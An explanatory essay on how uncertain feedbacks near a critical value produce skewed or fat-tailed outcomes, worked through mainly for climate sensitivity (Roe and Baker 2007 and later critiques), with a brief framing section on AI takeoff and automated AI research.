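# Feedback Amplification and Fat Tails in Climate Sensitivity and AI Takeoff

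## What are a feedback factor, a critical value and a fat tail?

A feedback is a process in which a change in a system causes further change in the same system. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and causes more warming. When feedbacks are strong, the final change is so sensitive to their strength that a modest error in measuring them can cause a large error in the forecast. Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, and people who forecast AI progress may now face a version of it too.

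Climate sensitivity is the global warming that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause once the climate has reached equilibrium. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Water vapour, clouds and shrinking ice change that figure, but nobody knows precisely by how much. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) observed that some thirty years of better computers and observations had barely narrowed the spread of published estimates. Those estimates peaked between 2 and 4.5 °C, with a long tail of small probabilities for much greater warming, which Roe and Baker attributed to the mathematics of feedback.

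AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems do most or all of the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow in that period. Forecasters express it as a growth rate, the level reached by some date, or the waiting time until some level. The idea of takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats Good's argument as a chain in which each system builds its successor. Parts of this process are already happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic says that the share of its research and development work that AI completed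 with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to this, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

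Both systems have a critical value, the feedback strength at which amplification stops being finite or growth starts to accelerate by itself. In the climate, it is a feedback factor of one. In models of AI research it is also one, but there the number measures the returns to research, that is, whether gains in research effort outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When the feedback is uncertain and near its critical value, the tail depends on how the outcome changes with distance from one and how much probability lies close to one, so the shared critical value does not establish that both systems have the same kind of tail.

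### The gain

The feedback factor, f, is the fraction of a change that a system feeds back as further change in the same direction. Suppose some outside push causes one unit of change, and f is 0.5. The first unit causes another half, the half causes a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and the total creeps up towards 2. For any f the total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + …

Call this sum S. Multiplying every term by f gives the same series without its leading 1, so fS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − f), as long as f is below one. S is the gain, which is the total response divided by the response without feedback. *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), a blog post on Roe and Baker's paper, derives the gain from the same series and notes that it applies to any system with linear feedback, where the fraction fed back stays the same regardless of the size of the change.

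| Feedback factor f | Gain 1/(1 − f) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

The table shows that the gain rises faster as f approaches 1. Raising f from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the gain from 2 to 2.04, but raising f from 0.95 to 0.96 increases it from 20 to 25.

Because of this steepness, several feedbacks together can amplify a change much more than the sum of their separate effects. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) gives the example of one feedback that would amplify a change by 50% on its own and another that would double it. Together they produce a total gain of 6, rather than the 2.5 found by adding the amplifications, because each feedback also amplifies the change that the other produces. The total gain has to be calculated from the sum of the feedback factors, which here is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. These figures also depend on what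 counts as the system "without feedback", so gains are comparable only when they use the same baseline.

At f = 1 the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + … and has no finite sum. Above one, every round is larger than the last. The formula still produces a number there (at f = 1.5 it gives −2), but that number is meaningless. Roe describes this as a breakdown of the model, because runaway growth cannot go on for ever and some process that the equations omit must eventually bring the system to a new balance. He also warns against the common mistake of assuming that every positive feedback runs away. When f is between zero and one, the feedback amplifies the change by a finite amount.

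Some climate papers swap the terms "feedback factor" and "gain". *Climate Sensitivity* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1984) uses "feedback factor" for the total amplification and "gain" for the fraction fed back, the reverse of the convention in electronics, and many later authors followed it. The paper's feedback factor of 3 to 4 is a gain of 3 to 4 in the terms used here, and an f of roughly 0.67 to 0.75.

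To show how uncertainty in f affects the gain, *This Climate Goes to Eleven* draws 10,000 random values of f from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The values of f are symmetric around the mean, but the resulting gains are skewed toward high values. The lowest quarter of the gains run from 1.3 to 2.1, and the highest quarter from 3.0 to almost 26. Halving the standard deviation lowers the largest gain to about 5, but moves the start of the highest quarter only from 3.0 to 2.7.

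### Fat tails

Whether a distribution has a fat tail depends on how quickly the chance of exceeding some level x shrinks as x grows. A distribution can be lopsided without having a fat tail.

For a normal distribution it shrinks extremely fast. The chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 44. At four standard deviations it is about 1 in 32,000, and at eight it is less than 1 in a quadrillion. In a fat tail, the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x:

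P(X > x) ≈ c / xᵃ

The power a is the tail index. Each doubling of x halves the probability if the index is one, and divides it by four if the index is two. There is no level beyond which larger values suddenly become negligible.

The index also determines whether the quantity has a finite mean. For a positive quantity, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). With an index of one, that curve is c/x, and the area under it up to x grows without limit, as c times the logarithm of x. So the mean is infinite at an index of one or below, and by a similar calculation the variance is infinite at two or below. Some sources instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index (*Economic Networks*, 2022).

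*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* collects estimates from real data, which convert to tail indices of about 1.3 for the populations of US cities, 0.83 for the intensity of solar flares and 0.80 for the intensity of wars, measured as battle deaths relative to the populations of the countries involved. If the last two follow their fitted power laws for arbitrarily large events, they have no finite mean. Any list of recorded wars still has a finite average, but that average is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because one enormous war can outweigh all the others.

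### Dividing by a distance that may be near zero

Even if the uncertainty about f is an ordinary bell curve with thin tails, the gain can have a fat tail because it is calculated by dividing by 1 − f.

Write u for the distance to the critical value, u = 1 − f, so that the gain is 1/u. The gain exceeds x when u lies between 0 and 1/x, which is to say when f lies in a strip of width 1/x just below one. A gain above 100 needs an f between 0.99 and 1. The probability of this is the area under the density of f over that strip. As x grows the strip becomes so thin that the density hardly varies across it, and the area is close to height times width:

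P(gain > x) ≈ p(1) / x

where p(1) is the probability density of f at one. If p(1) is positive, the gain has a fat tail with an index of one, and its mean is infinite. Nothing else about the distribution of f affects the index. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves the same result formally for the reciprocal of any random variable whose density is continuous and positive at zero.

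If the feedback factor has a continuous density that is positive at one, some probability also lies above one, where no finite gain exists. An analyst can report those cases separately as a chance of runaway, or discard them and rescale the rest, which changes the tail's constant but not its index. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of runaway is about 3 in 100,000.

The same mechanism also occurs outside feedback systems. Researchers found that relative changes in the length of hospital waiting lists follow a power law, and took this as a sign that the lists regulate themselves. Sornette, in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization*, showed that the power law can arise without self-regulation. Calculating a relative change means dividing by the length of the list, which is enough to produce a power law if that length can come close to zero.

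What if the density of f shrinks to zero at the critical value? Suppose that near one it behaves like C(1 − f)ᵏ, for some positive k. The area over the strip is then

P(gain > x) ≈ C / ((k + 1) xᵏ⁺¹)

and the tail index rises to k + 1. Four simple distributions of f, each starting at zero, show how much this changes:

| Density of f | Chance of gain above 10 | Chance of gain above 100 | Mean gain |
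|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | infinite |
| 2(1 − f), reaching zero at one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 3(1 − f)², reaching zero at one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Flat from 0 to 0.9, zero above | none | none | 2.6 |

The bottom row has no fat tail because f never gets within 0.1 of the critical value. Its mean gain is finite but depends on where the density is chosen to stop. The mean is 4.7 if the flat stretch runs to 0.99 and 6.9 if it runs to 0.999, and each additional 9 in the cutoff adds about 2.3.

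Transport economists face the same problem when they estimate how much travellers would pay to save time, because they divide one uncertain coefficient by another. In *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, Daly, Hess and Train (2012) proved a theorem about when such ratios have a finite mean and variance. It agrees with the k + 1 rule: if the denominator's density is positive at zero, the ratio has no finite mean; if the density is triangular and just touches zero, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite; and if there is a gap around zero, both are finite. They also showed that the problem can be hard to see in simulations. In ten simulations of ten million draws each, a flat density touching zero produced an average of about 60, which looks ordinary even though the true mean is infinite. A careful analyst might have noticed that the simulated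 variance was about two billion, and that the average varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 14. For the triangular density, whose true mean is finite, the average varied by only about 0.01.

If an outcome grows as the distance to the critical value raised to the power −γ, the same argument gives a tail index of (k + 1)/γ. The reciprocal is the case γ = 1, and an outcome that grows faster than the reciprocal has a fatter tail. An outcome that stays finite as the feedback passes through its critical value gets no fat tail from this mechanism, however uncertain the feedback is.

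### How much the data can say

Large gains can still be unlikely when the index is one. For the bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, p(1) is about 0.0013, so the chance of a gain above 1,000 is around 1 in 750,000. The power law is also a good approximation only at large gains. At a gain of 10, the true probability is ten times p(1)/x, and the two come within about a quarter of each other only near a gain of 100. At gains that large, a model with constant feedback may no longer describe any real system.

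The harder problem is that measurements constrain p(1) least, because evidence about f mostly fixes the distribution's centre and spread. A symmetric triangular distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as that bell curve ends at f = 0.845, so the gain never exceeds 6.5. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks much like the bell curve but has slightly heavier tails, and its density at f = 1 is about ten times the bell curve's. A few dozen estimates of f could not reliably distinguish the three distributions, yet the triangular one puts a hard limit on the gain, while the other two give it an infinite mean.

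Roe and Baker assumed, as is common practice, that errors in f follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. They acknowledged that the extreme tail of their result was "a consequence of our choice of a Gaussian". Under other distributions, the result is still skewed towards high values because of the curvature of 1/(1 − f), but it follows a power law far out in the tail only if f can come arbitrarily close to one.

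## Why does uncertainty about feedbacks make climate sensitivity fat-tailed?

The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre and, when its climate is in balance, radiates the same amount to space as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere cuts the outgoing heat by about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then gains more energy than it loses, so it warms until the outgoing heat again equals the absorbed sunlight.

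The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. From space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 K (−18 °C), which has to warm by about 0.26 °C to shed one more watt per square metre. Offsetting 4 watts per square metre would therefore take a little over 1 °C of warming. Climate models that allow only the surface temperature to change give a slightly higher figure, 0.30 to 0.31 °C per watt. Roe and Baker took their value of 1.2 °C for the warming from a doubling without feedbacks, written ΔT₀, from these model results.

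Warming also changes the air and the surface in ways that trap more heat. If each degree traps a further C watts, the total warming ΔT has to satisfy

ΔT = λ₀(ΔR + CΔT)

where ΔR is the 4 watts from carbon dioxide and λ₀ is the warming per watt. Solving for ΔT gives

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f), with f = λ₀C

which is the gain multiplied by 1.2 °C. Each degree of warming sheds about 3.3 watts per square metre, and f is the share of those watts that feedbacks trap again. At f = 0.65 they trap about 2.1 of the 3.3. At the critical value they trap all of them, and warming no longer brings the planet any closer to balance.

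### The feedbacks that make up f

Most of f comes from four processes. Warmer air holds more water vapour. Melting ice and snow uncover darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so changes in their height and extent could in principle amplify or reduce warming. The lapse rate, or how quickly air cools with height, provides a negative feedback because the upper air warms more than the surface, and warm upper air loses heat to space easily.

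In *An Assessment of Climate Feedbacks in Coupled Ocean–Atmosphere Models*, Soden and Held measured these feedbacks in 14 climate models running the same scenario for the twenty-first century. They multiplied the change in each variable by its effect on the planet's radiation, which they took from a single model. Clouds affect radiation in too complicated a way for this method, so they calculated the cloud feedback by subtracting the other feedbacks from each model's total response. The table gives their averages, with the spreads for water vapour and lapse rate from Bony (2005). Dividing each average by 3.2 watts, the extra heat these models radiate per degree of warming, gives the feedback factor.

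| Feedback | Average (W/m² per °C) | Standard deviation between models | Feedback factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Lapse rate | −0.84 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Clouds | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Ice and snow | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.90 | | 0.59 |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still adds feedbacks in this way. The sum in its 2021 assessment figure, *An overview of physical and biogeochemical feedbacks in the climate system*, also includes some biological and chemical terms.

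Hansen and colleagues did such a calculation in 1984, long before Roe and Baker. They doubled the carbon dioxide in a global climate model, which warmed by about 4 °C. To find out why, they took the changes in water vapour, clouds and ice from that model and put them one at a time into a simpler model of a single column of air. In the terms used here, the feedback factors were 0.40 for water vapour and lapse rate together, 0.22 for clouds and 0.09 for ice and snow, which add up to an f of 0.71 and give a gain of about 3.5. Ice and snow alone would have added only about 0.1 °C to the basic 1.2 °C of warming, but on top of the other feedbacks they added about 1 °C.

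They acknowledged that their treatment of clouds was crude. When they let the clouds in the column model thicken as the air grew moister, the cloud feedback practically vanished. Without it, the feedbacks sum to an f of 0.49 and the warming is about 2.4 °C, so one doubtful assumption about clouds accounted for more than 1.5 °C of the warming.

### How the errors combine

Roe and Baker converted Soden and Held's results into feedback factors of 0.31 for water vapour and lapse rate combined, 0.22 for clouds and 0.09 for ice and snow, with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.02. The factors sum to 0.62. If the errors in the separate feedbacks are independent, their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.13, and clouds account for almost nine tenths of the variance. The same method applied to an older compilation of models by Robert Colman gives a sum of 0.70 and a standard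 deviation of 0.14.

In this calculation, how much a feedback contributes to the uncertainty in f depends only on the feedback's own uncertainty, not on its size. In Colman's compilation, the ice feedback averages 0.11 and the combined water vapour and lapse rate feedback averages 0.42, but both have a standard deviation of 0.06, so they contribute equally.

It is doubtful, though, that the feedbacks are independent. The water vapour and lapse rate feedbacks have spreads of 0.18 and 0.26 watts, which would combine to 0.32 if the two were independent. Soden and Held found a combined spread of only 0.10, because models whose upper air warms more also have moister upper air, and the two effects largely cancel. Roe and Baker therefore treated the pair as one feedback.

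Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found that the remaining feedbacks also offset each other. Across 12 of the same models, those with strong cloud feedbacks tended to have weaker feedbacks from ice and from water vapour and lapse rate. The variance of f was 0.008, half what it would have been if the feedbacks were independent. To test whether this was chance, he shuffled the feedbacks among the models 100,000 times, and only 0.3% of the shuffles produced a variance that low.

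The offsetting may be physically real. It may also be partly an artefact of calculating the cloud feedback as a remainder, or a sign that modellers adjusted their models until the results looked reasonable. If they did, the models agree with each other more than the underlying knowledge justifies. Huybers obtained a 95% range for climate sensitivity of 2.1 to 5.5 °C with the offsetting and 1.9 to 8.0 °C without it. Removing the offsetting barely changes the lower bound, but it raises the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C from about 0.1% to about 1.3%.

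### From a bell curve to a fat tail

Roe and Baker's bell curve for f has mean f̄ and standard deviation σ. To convert it into a distribution of warming, we match each narrow interval of f to the corresponding interval of warming, which has the same probability. As f approaches one, equal steps in f cover wider and wider ranges of warming, so the probability in each step is spread more thinly.

Rearranging ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f) gives f = 1 − ΔT₀/ΔT. The slope of this curve, ΔT₀/ΔT², is the amount of f that corresponds to one degree of warming. The probability density of warming is the density of f multiplied by that slope:

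h(ΔT) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × (ΔT₀ / ΔT²) × exp{ −½ [(1 − f̄ − ΔT₀/ΔT) / σ]² }

When ΔT is very large, the exponential is nearly constant, so the probability density falls as 1/ΔT². The probability of exceeding ΔT therefore falls as 1/ΔT, which gives the same tail index of one already derived for the gain.

In the paper's worked example, f has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which Roe and Baker considered typical of the model studies. These values are between Soden and Held's figures and Colman's. The median warming is 1.2/0.35, or about 3.4 °C. The 5th percentile of f is 0.44, which gives 2.1 °C of warming, and the 95th is 0.86, which gives 8.8 °C. Both percentiles are 0.21 from the mean, but the lower one gives 1.3 °C less warming than the median and the higher one gives 5.4 °C more.

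About 0.4% of the probability lies at an f of one or more, where the formula has no meaning. Discarding it and rescaling the rest lowers the 95th percentile to about 8.5 °C, so the runaway cases have little effect in this example.

The tail follows an exact power law only at absurdly high temperatures. In the example, the chance of exceeding 5 °C is about 20%, falling to 3.5% for 10 °C, 0.9% for 20 °C and 0.3% for 40 °C. These successive doublings of temperature divide the probability by 5.6, 3.8 and 2.8. A power law with an index of one would divide it by 2 each time, and the distribution approaches that ratio only above 40 °C. At the temperatures that matter for policy, the distribution is strongly skewed, but its tail falls much faster than 1/ΔT. The mean is infinite only if arbitrarily high temperatures are included. If the distribution is cut off at some very high temperature, raising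 the cutoff tenfold adds only about 0.23 °C to the mean.

All this assumes that f stays the same as the planet warms. Roe and Baker checked two reasons why it might not: a hotter planet sheds heat more effectively, and the water vapour feedback weakens as the air gets warmer. Together these reduce f by about 0.003 per degree. For 3 °C of warming, the reduction is about 0.01, which they reasonably called small. They estimated that removing the skew would take an effect about 25 times as strong. But the reduction grows with warming, so it greatly changes the far tail. If f falls by 0.003 for every degree, a feedback factor that starts at exactly one produces 20 °C of warming instead of an infinite amount.

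The formula also contains an implicit assumption about f. Roe and Baker showed that it matches a Bayesian calculation (one that updates a starting belief with data) that starts with all values of f equally likely. Some earlier studies instead started with all values of the warming equally likely. This removes the factor 1/ΔT², so the density levels off at high temperatures instead of falling to zero. The total probability is then infinite unless the analyst imposes an upper limit, and that limit largely determines the tail.

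### How well does the formula fit?

Roe and Baker's best test used climateprediction.net, an experiment that ran one climate model thousands of times with different settings for clouds and other processes. They put the figures from Soden and Held and from Colman into the formula and compared the resulting curves with the distribution from about 5,700 of those runs. The curves matched "quite well", even though neither set of inputs came from the experiment. They got a closer match with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which they chose to fit the runs.

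They then fitted the formula to six other studies, including one that used reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past 700 years. The fits were generally good, with some differences in the tails. This is weaker evidence, because a formula with two adjustable numbers will match most curves that have a single peak and lean to the right. The fitted means ran from 0.15 to 0.86 and the standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.35, so the studies agreed much more about the shape of the curve than about the feedbacks. Fitting one study based on climate observations required a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.35, which puts about a third of the probability at an f of one or more. That study had also used an equation of the same form, so the match was almost guaranteed.

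Roe and Baker listed some weaknesses of their analysis in slides about the work. The distribution of f cannot strictly be normal, the analysis is linear "in a very nonlinear world", and the conclusions come from models rather than observations. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, wrote in October 2007 that Hansen and colleagues in 1984 and Michael Schlesinger in 1988 had already shown essentially the same result, but it called Roe and Baker's treatment probably the clearest so far.

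### Would better measurements shrink the tail?

Roe and Baker argued that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would barely narrow the range of climate sensitivity, and that this was a likely reason why the range had not narrowed in thirty years.

The claim is easy to check by keeping the mean of f at 0.65 and changing the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C, with f below one | Chance of f at one or more |
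|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.003% | negligible |

Roe and Baker were right that reducing uncertainty about feedbacks does little to change the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C. Cutting the standard deviation of the feedback factor from 0.30 to 0.10 would be a major scientific achievement, but it would only move that chance from 14% to 18%. A narrower distribution shifts some probability out of this range towards the centre and some into it from the extreme tail, and these changes roughly cancel over a wide range of standard deviations.

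For warming above 8 °C, the claim holds only when the uncertainty is very large, and even then partly because of how we count the cases where f reaches one. If we exclude them, reducing the uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.20 barely changes the chance of exceeding 8 °C. But a wide distribution has many such cases, and if we count them as extreme outcomes, the chance falls from 25% to 16%. A further reduction to 0.10 cuts it to about 2%. The paper acknowledges in its text that smaller uncertainty steadily reduces the chance of very large warming, but its abstract describes the probability of large increases as "relatively insensitive" to such reductions, which is true of moderately large warming but false of the extreme tail.

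Roe and Baker also removed the extreme tail by discarding every value of f that would give more than 8 °C of warming. The chance of exceeding 5 °C then stays between about 12% and 16% as the standard deviation of f goes from 0.10 to 0.30. So the persistent uncertainty just above the usual range does not depend on a fat tail.

Some of the spread in f may be impossible to remove through better measurement. Roe and Baker allowed that σ could reflect real variation in feedback strength as well as ignorance about it.

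### What it meant for climate targets

*Science* published the paper alongside *Call Off the Quest*, a commentary by the climate scientists Myles Allen and David Frame. They argued that if nobody could rule out high sensitivities, governments should stop waiting for a firm upper limit and avoid committing early to a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide. A common proposal was 450 parts per million, which would keep warming below 2 °C if climate sensitivity had its usual central value. Allen and Frame preferred a target that future governments could lower if the planet warmed faster than expected, partly because very high warming takes a long time to arrive.

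Roe and Baker's example shows why a fixed concentration target looked unsafe. Raising carbon dioxide from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 450 has about 68% of the heating effect of doubling it. The median eventual warming would be about 2.3 °C, with a 32% chance of less than 2 °C and a 10% chance of more than 4.5 °C. RealClimate overstated the danger when it wrote that 450 parts per million was much more likely to cause warming above 4.5 °C than below 2 °C.

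RealClimate agreed that targets should be adjustable, but thought Allen and Frame had reversed the precautionary principle. Revising a target downwards depends on governments acting quickly, which they seldom do, and a late correction would be expensive. RealClimate favoured starting well below 450 ppm and revising from there. One reader commented that Allen and Frame seemed to expect sensible behaviour from our descendants but not from us. This objection seems fair, because relying on a correction that may come too late is riskier when extreme warming is harder to rule out.

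In 2010 the US government needed a distribution of climate sensitivity to calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A working group adjusted four candidate distributions to match the same IPCC judgement: a median of 3 °C and two thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5 °C (EPA 2010). The 95th percentile was 7.1 °C for Roe and Baker's distribution and between 5.2 and 6.0 °C for the other three. The group chose Roe and Baker's because it was the only one based on physical theory and because its 95th percentile was closest to those in earlier studies.

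The upper tail depended on how the group interpreted the IPCC's wording. The IPCC had called 3 °C the "most likely value", which the group took to mean the median. Reading it as the mean would have put the 95th percentile at 5.6 °C, and reading it as the peak of the distribution would have put it at 8.6 °C. The group also set the probability of anything above 10 °C to zero, which removed the fat tail, and the mean came out at 3.5 °C. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out the newer estimates of the social cost that US regulators used in December 2023.

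## Does the climate tail survive criticism and newer evidence?

Roe and Baker claimed that better knowledge of feedbacks would barely narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Within two years, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) disputed this in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*. They used the same formula and bell curve for f but concluded that the range of warming narrows almost in proportion to the range of f. Other critics then questioned the formula itself, and later assessments combined kinds of evidence that earlier studies had mostly used separately. Estimates are still skewed towards high warming, though less than in 2007. There is much less support for a power-law tail than for this skew.

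### Two measures of spread

Suppose f varies only slightly around its mean f̄. The curve ΔT₀/(1 − f) is then almost straight over the range that matters, and the spread of warming is the spread of f multiplied by the slope of the curve:

spread of ΔT ≈ ΔT₀ / (1 − f̄)² × spread of f

With f̄ at 0.65, the multiplier is about 9.8, so reducing the spread of f by 0.01 reduces the spread of warming by about 0.1 °C. When f is very uncertain, the bend in the curve means that narrowing the spread of f narrows the spread of warming slightly more than proportionally. Hannart and colleagues measured spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution, because the standard deviation of warming is infinite under Roe and Baker's bell curve.

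Roe and Baker had looked at something else, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C. Both results come out of the same curves, with the mean of f held at 0.65 and cases where f reaches one counted in the last column:

| Standard deviation of f | Width of the middle half of warming | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.1 °C | 18% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 1.4 °C | 18% | 20% |
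| 0.05 | 0.7 °C | 5% | 5% |

Halving the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 more than halves the width of the middle half of the sensitivity distribution but leaves the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C unchanged. Hannart and colleagues pointed out that this happens with any fixed interval somewhat above the centre of a distribution. The interval's probability is close to zero when the spread is very small or very large, and it peaks in between, where changing the spread hardly affects it. They called the result a "pure mathematical artefact" and put the spread of f among current models at about 0.09, where the chance starts to fall steeply as the spread narrows.

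Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, replied that this criticism went too far. They accepted that the range narrows, but held that the probability beyond 4.5 °C remains "stubbornly persistent". The table only partly supports them, since that probability falls from 34% to 20% when the spread of f halves. Hannart and colleagues were right that research on feedbacks reduces uncertainty in general, but Roe and Baker were right on the narrower point that such research would not soon let a government ignore warming of 5 or 6 °C.

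Hannart and colleagues also found the bell curve inconvenient, because it gives warming no finite mean, and preferred distributions such as the log-normal or the gamma for the distance 1 − f. This choice matters more for the far tail than the argument about spread does. With the same mean and standard deviation as Roe and Baker's example, a log-normal distance lowers the chance of more than 10 °C from 3.5% to about 0.3%. It also removes the fat tail, because its density falls to zero faster than any power of the distance as f approaches 1. A gamma distribution would leave a fat tail with an index of about 7, so warming would have a finite mean and variance.

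### Should f be symmetric?

That makes the shape of f important, and Roe and Armour tried to justify it from observations. They measured skew by comparing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile with the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. If the percentiles of f lie a distance d on either side of its mean, the ratio is

(1 − f̄ + d) / (1 − f̄ − d)

In Roe and Baker's example, d is 0.21 and the ratio is about 4. To lower the ratio to 2 while keeping the distribution of f symmetric around 0.65, scientists would have to cut its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.07. Otherwise, the distribution would have to lean clearly towards low values.

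Roe and Armour expect symmetry because of the planet's energy budget. We can estimate climate sensitivity without modelling clouds or water vapour by dividing the warming so far by the net heating that caused it, then scaling the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. They used 0.76 ± 0.11 °C for the warming and 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre for the heating, after subtracting the heat absorbed by the oceans. Most of the uncertainty in the heating comes from aerosols, fine particles that offset a poorly known part of the greenhouse effect.

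The central estimate of the heating is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, so the calculation divides by a number that may be close to zero. This produces the fat tail in the gain. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for climate sensitivity are 1.5, 3.0 and 12.1 °C. The same observations give a feedback factor f of roughly 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Since the error in the heating is close to symmetric, the error in f should be too.

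This is a good argument about the middle of the distribution, but it does little to constrain the density at f = 1. The estimated uncertainty in aerosol heating is partly based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether it follows a bell curve several standard deviations from the mean.

### Feedbacks that change with temperature

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, attacked the formula. The relation ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f) keeps only the first term of a series, and it does so even where that term vanishes. They added the next term:

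(1 − f)/λ₀ × ΔT + aΔT² = ΔR

Here ΔR and λ₀ keep their earlier values of 4 watts per square metre and 0.3 °C per watt. The new coefficient, a, describes how the planet's ability to shed heat changes as it warms, and a positive value means that the ability improves. At f = 1 the first term disappears and the equation gives

ΔT = √(ΔR/a)

which is finite. For a = 0.01 it is 20 °C, the figure already found for a feedback factor that falls by 0.003 per degree. For a = 0.06 it is 8.2 °C. Nothing special happens at f = 1 any more, and values above one simply give somewhat more warming.

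Roe and Baker had claimed to check for this in 2007. Zaliapin and Ghil pointed out that the check replaced ΔT² with ΔT times a constant, which makes the equation linear again and so brings back the infinity. Their criticism is mathematically correct.

Roe and Baker (2011) replied in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)* that *a* is too small to matter. They collected twelve estimates from published model experiments, eight positive and four negative, ranging from about −0.06 to 0.06. Zaliapin and Ghil had drawn their curves for values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Roe and Armour added that at *a* = 0.06 the skew ratio only falls from 4.0 to 2.8, and that removing the skew would take a value twenty times as large.

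Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, conceded that a straight-line relation with an uncertain slope is a legitimate model, and said this removed their main concern. They still denied that the relation holds over a wide range of temperatures, and they doubted that the feedback factor f should follow a bell curve, because a bell curve usually requires adding many independent contributions, and feedbacks interact.

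Four of those twelve estimates were negative, which means that warming makes the planet worse at shedding heat. In 2015 Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot calculated how this affects the tail in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*. They define a with the opposite sign, but in the convention used above, their survey of climate models gave a range of −0.06 to 0.04. A hotter planet radiates more efficiently, which contributes about +0.02. The water vapour feedback also strengthens with warming, and in one simple model of the atmosphere this outweighs the extra radiation and leaves a total of about −0.05. Ice and snow raise a, because their feedback weakens as they melt. Nobody knows what clouds contribute.

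When a is negative, warming strengthens the feedback, which causes more warming. If f is high enough, the equation has no solution, and the planet warms until some process outside the equation stops it. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, this happens when f, measured before any warming, exceeds 1 − 2λ₀√(|a|ΔR). This threshold is about 0.83 for a = −0.02 and 0.71 for a = −0.06, so equilibrium can disappear while f is still well below one.

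When these values are put into Roe and Baker's example, the results depend heavily on the sign. Each row keeps the standard deviation of f at 0.13 and shifts the mean so that the central estimate stays at 3.4 °C, which Roe and Baker insisted was necessary for a fair comparison. Cases with no equilibrium count as exceeding every threshold.

| a (W/m² per °C²) | Above 4.5 °C | Above 8 °C | Above 20 °C |
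|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 21% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 0 (Roe and Baker) | 26% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| −0.02 | 28% | 9.2% | 6% |
| −0.06 | 31% | 18% | 18% |

The first column barely changes, so Roe and Baker were right that nonlinearity of this size has little effect on the moderately high values that most of the debate concerned. The last column changes by a factor of tens of thousands. The claim of a fat tail is about that column, and it fails whether a is positive or negative. If a is positive, the tail thins as fast as a bell curve instead of following a power law. If a is negative, warming rises to a finite level (8.2 °C for a = −0.06) and then jumps to some hotter state whose temperature the equation cannot predict.

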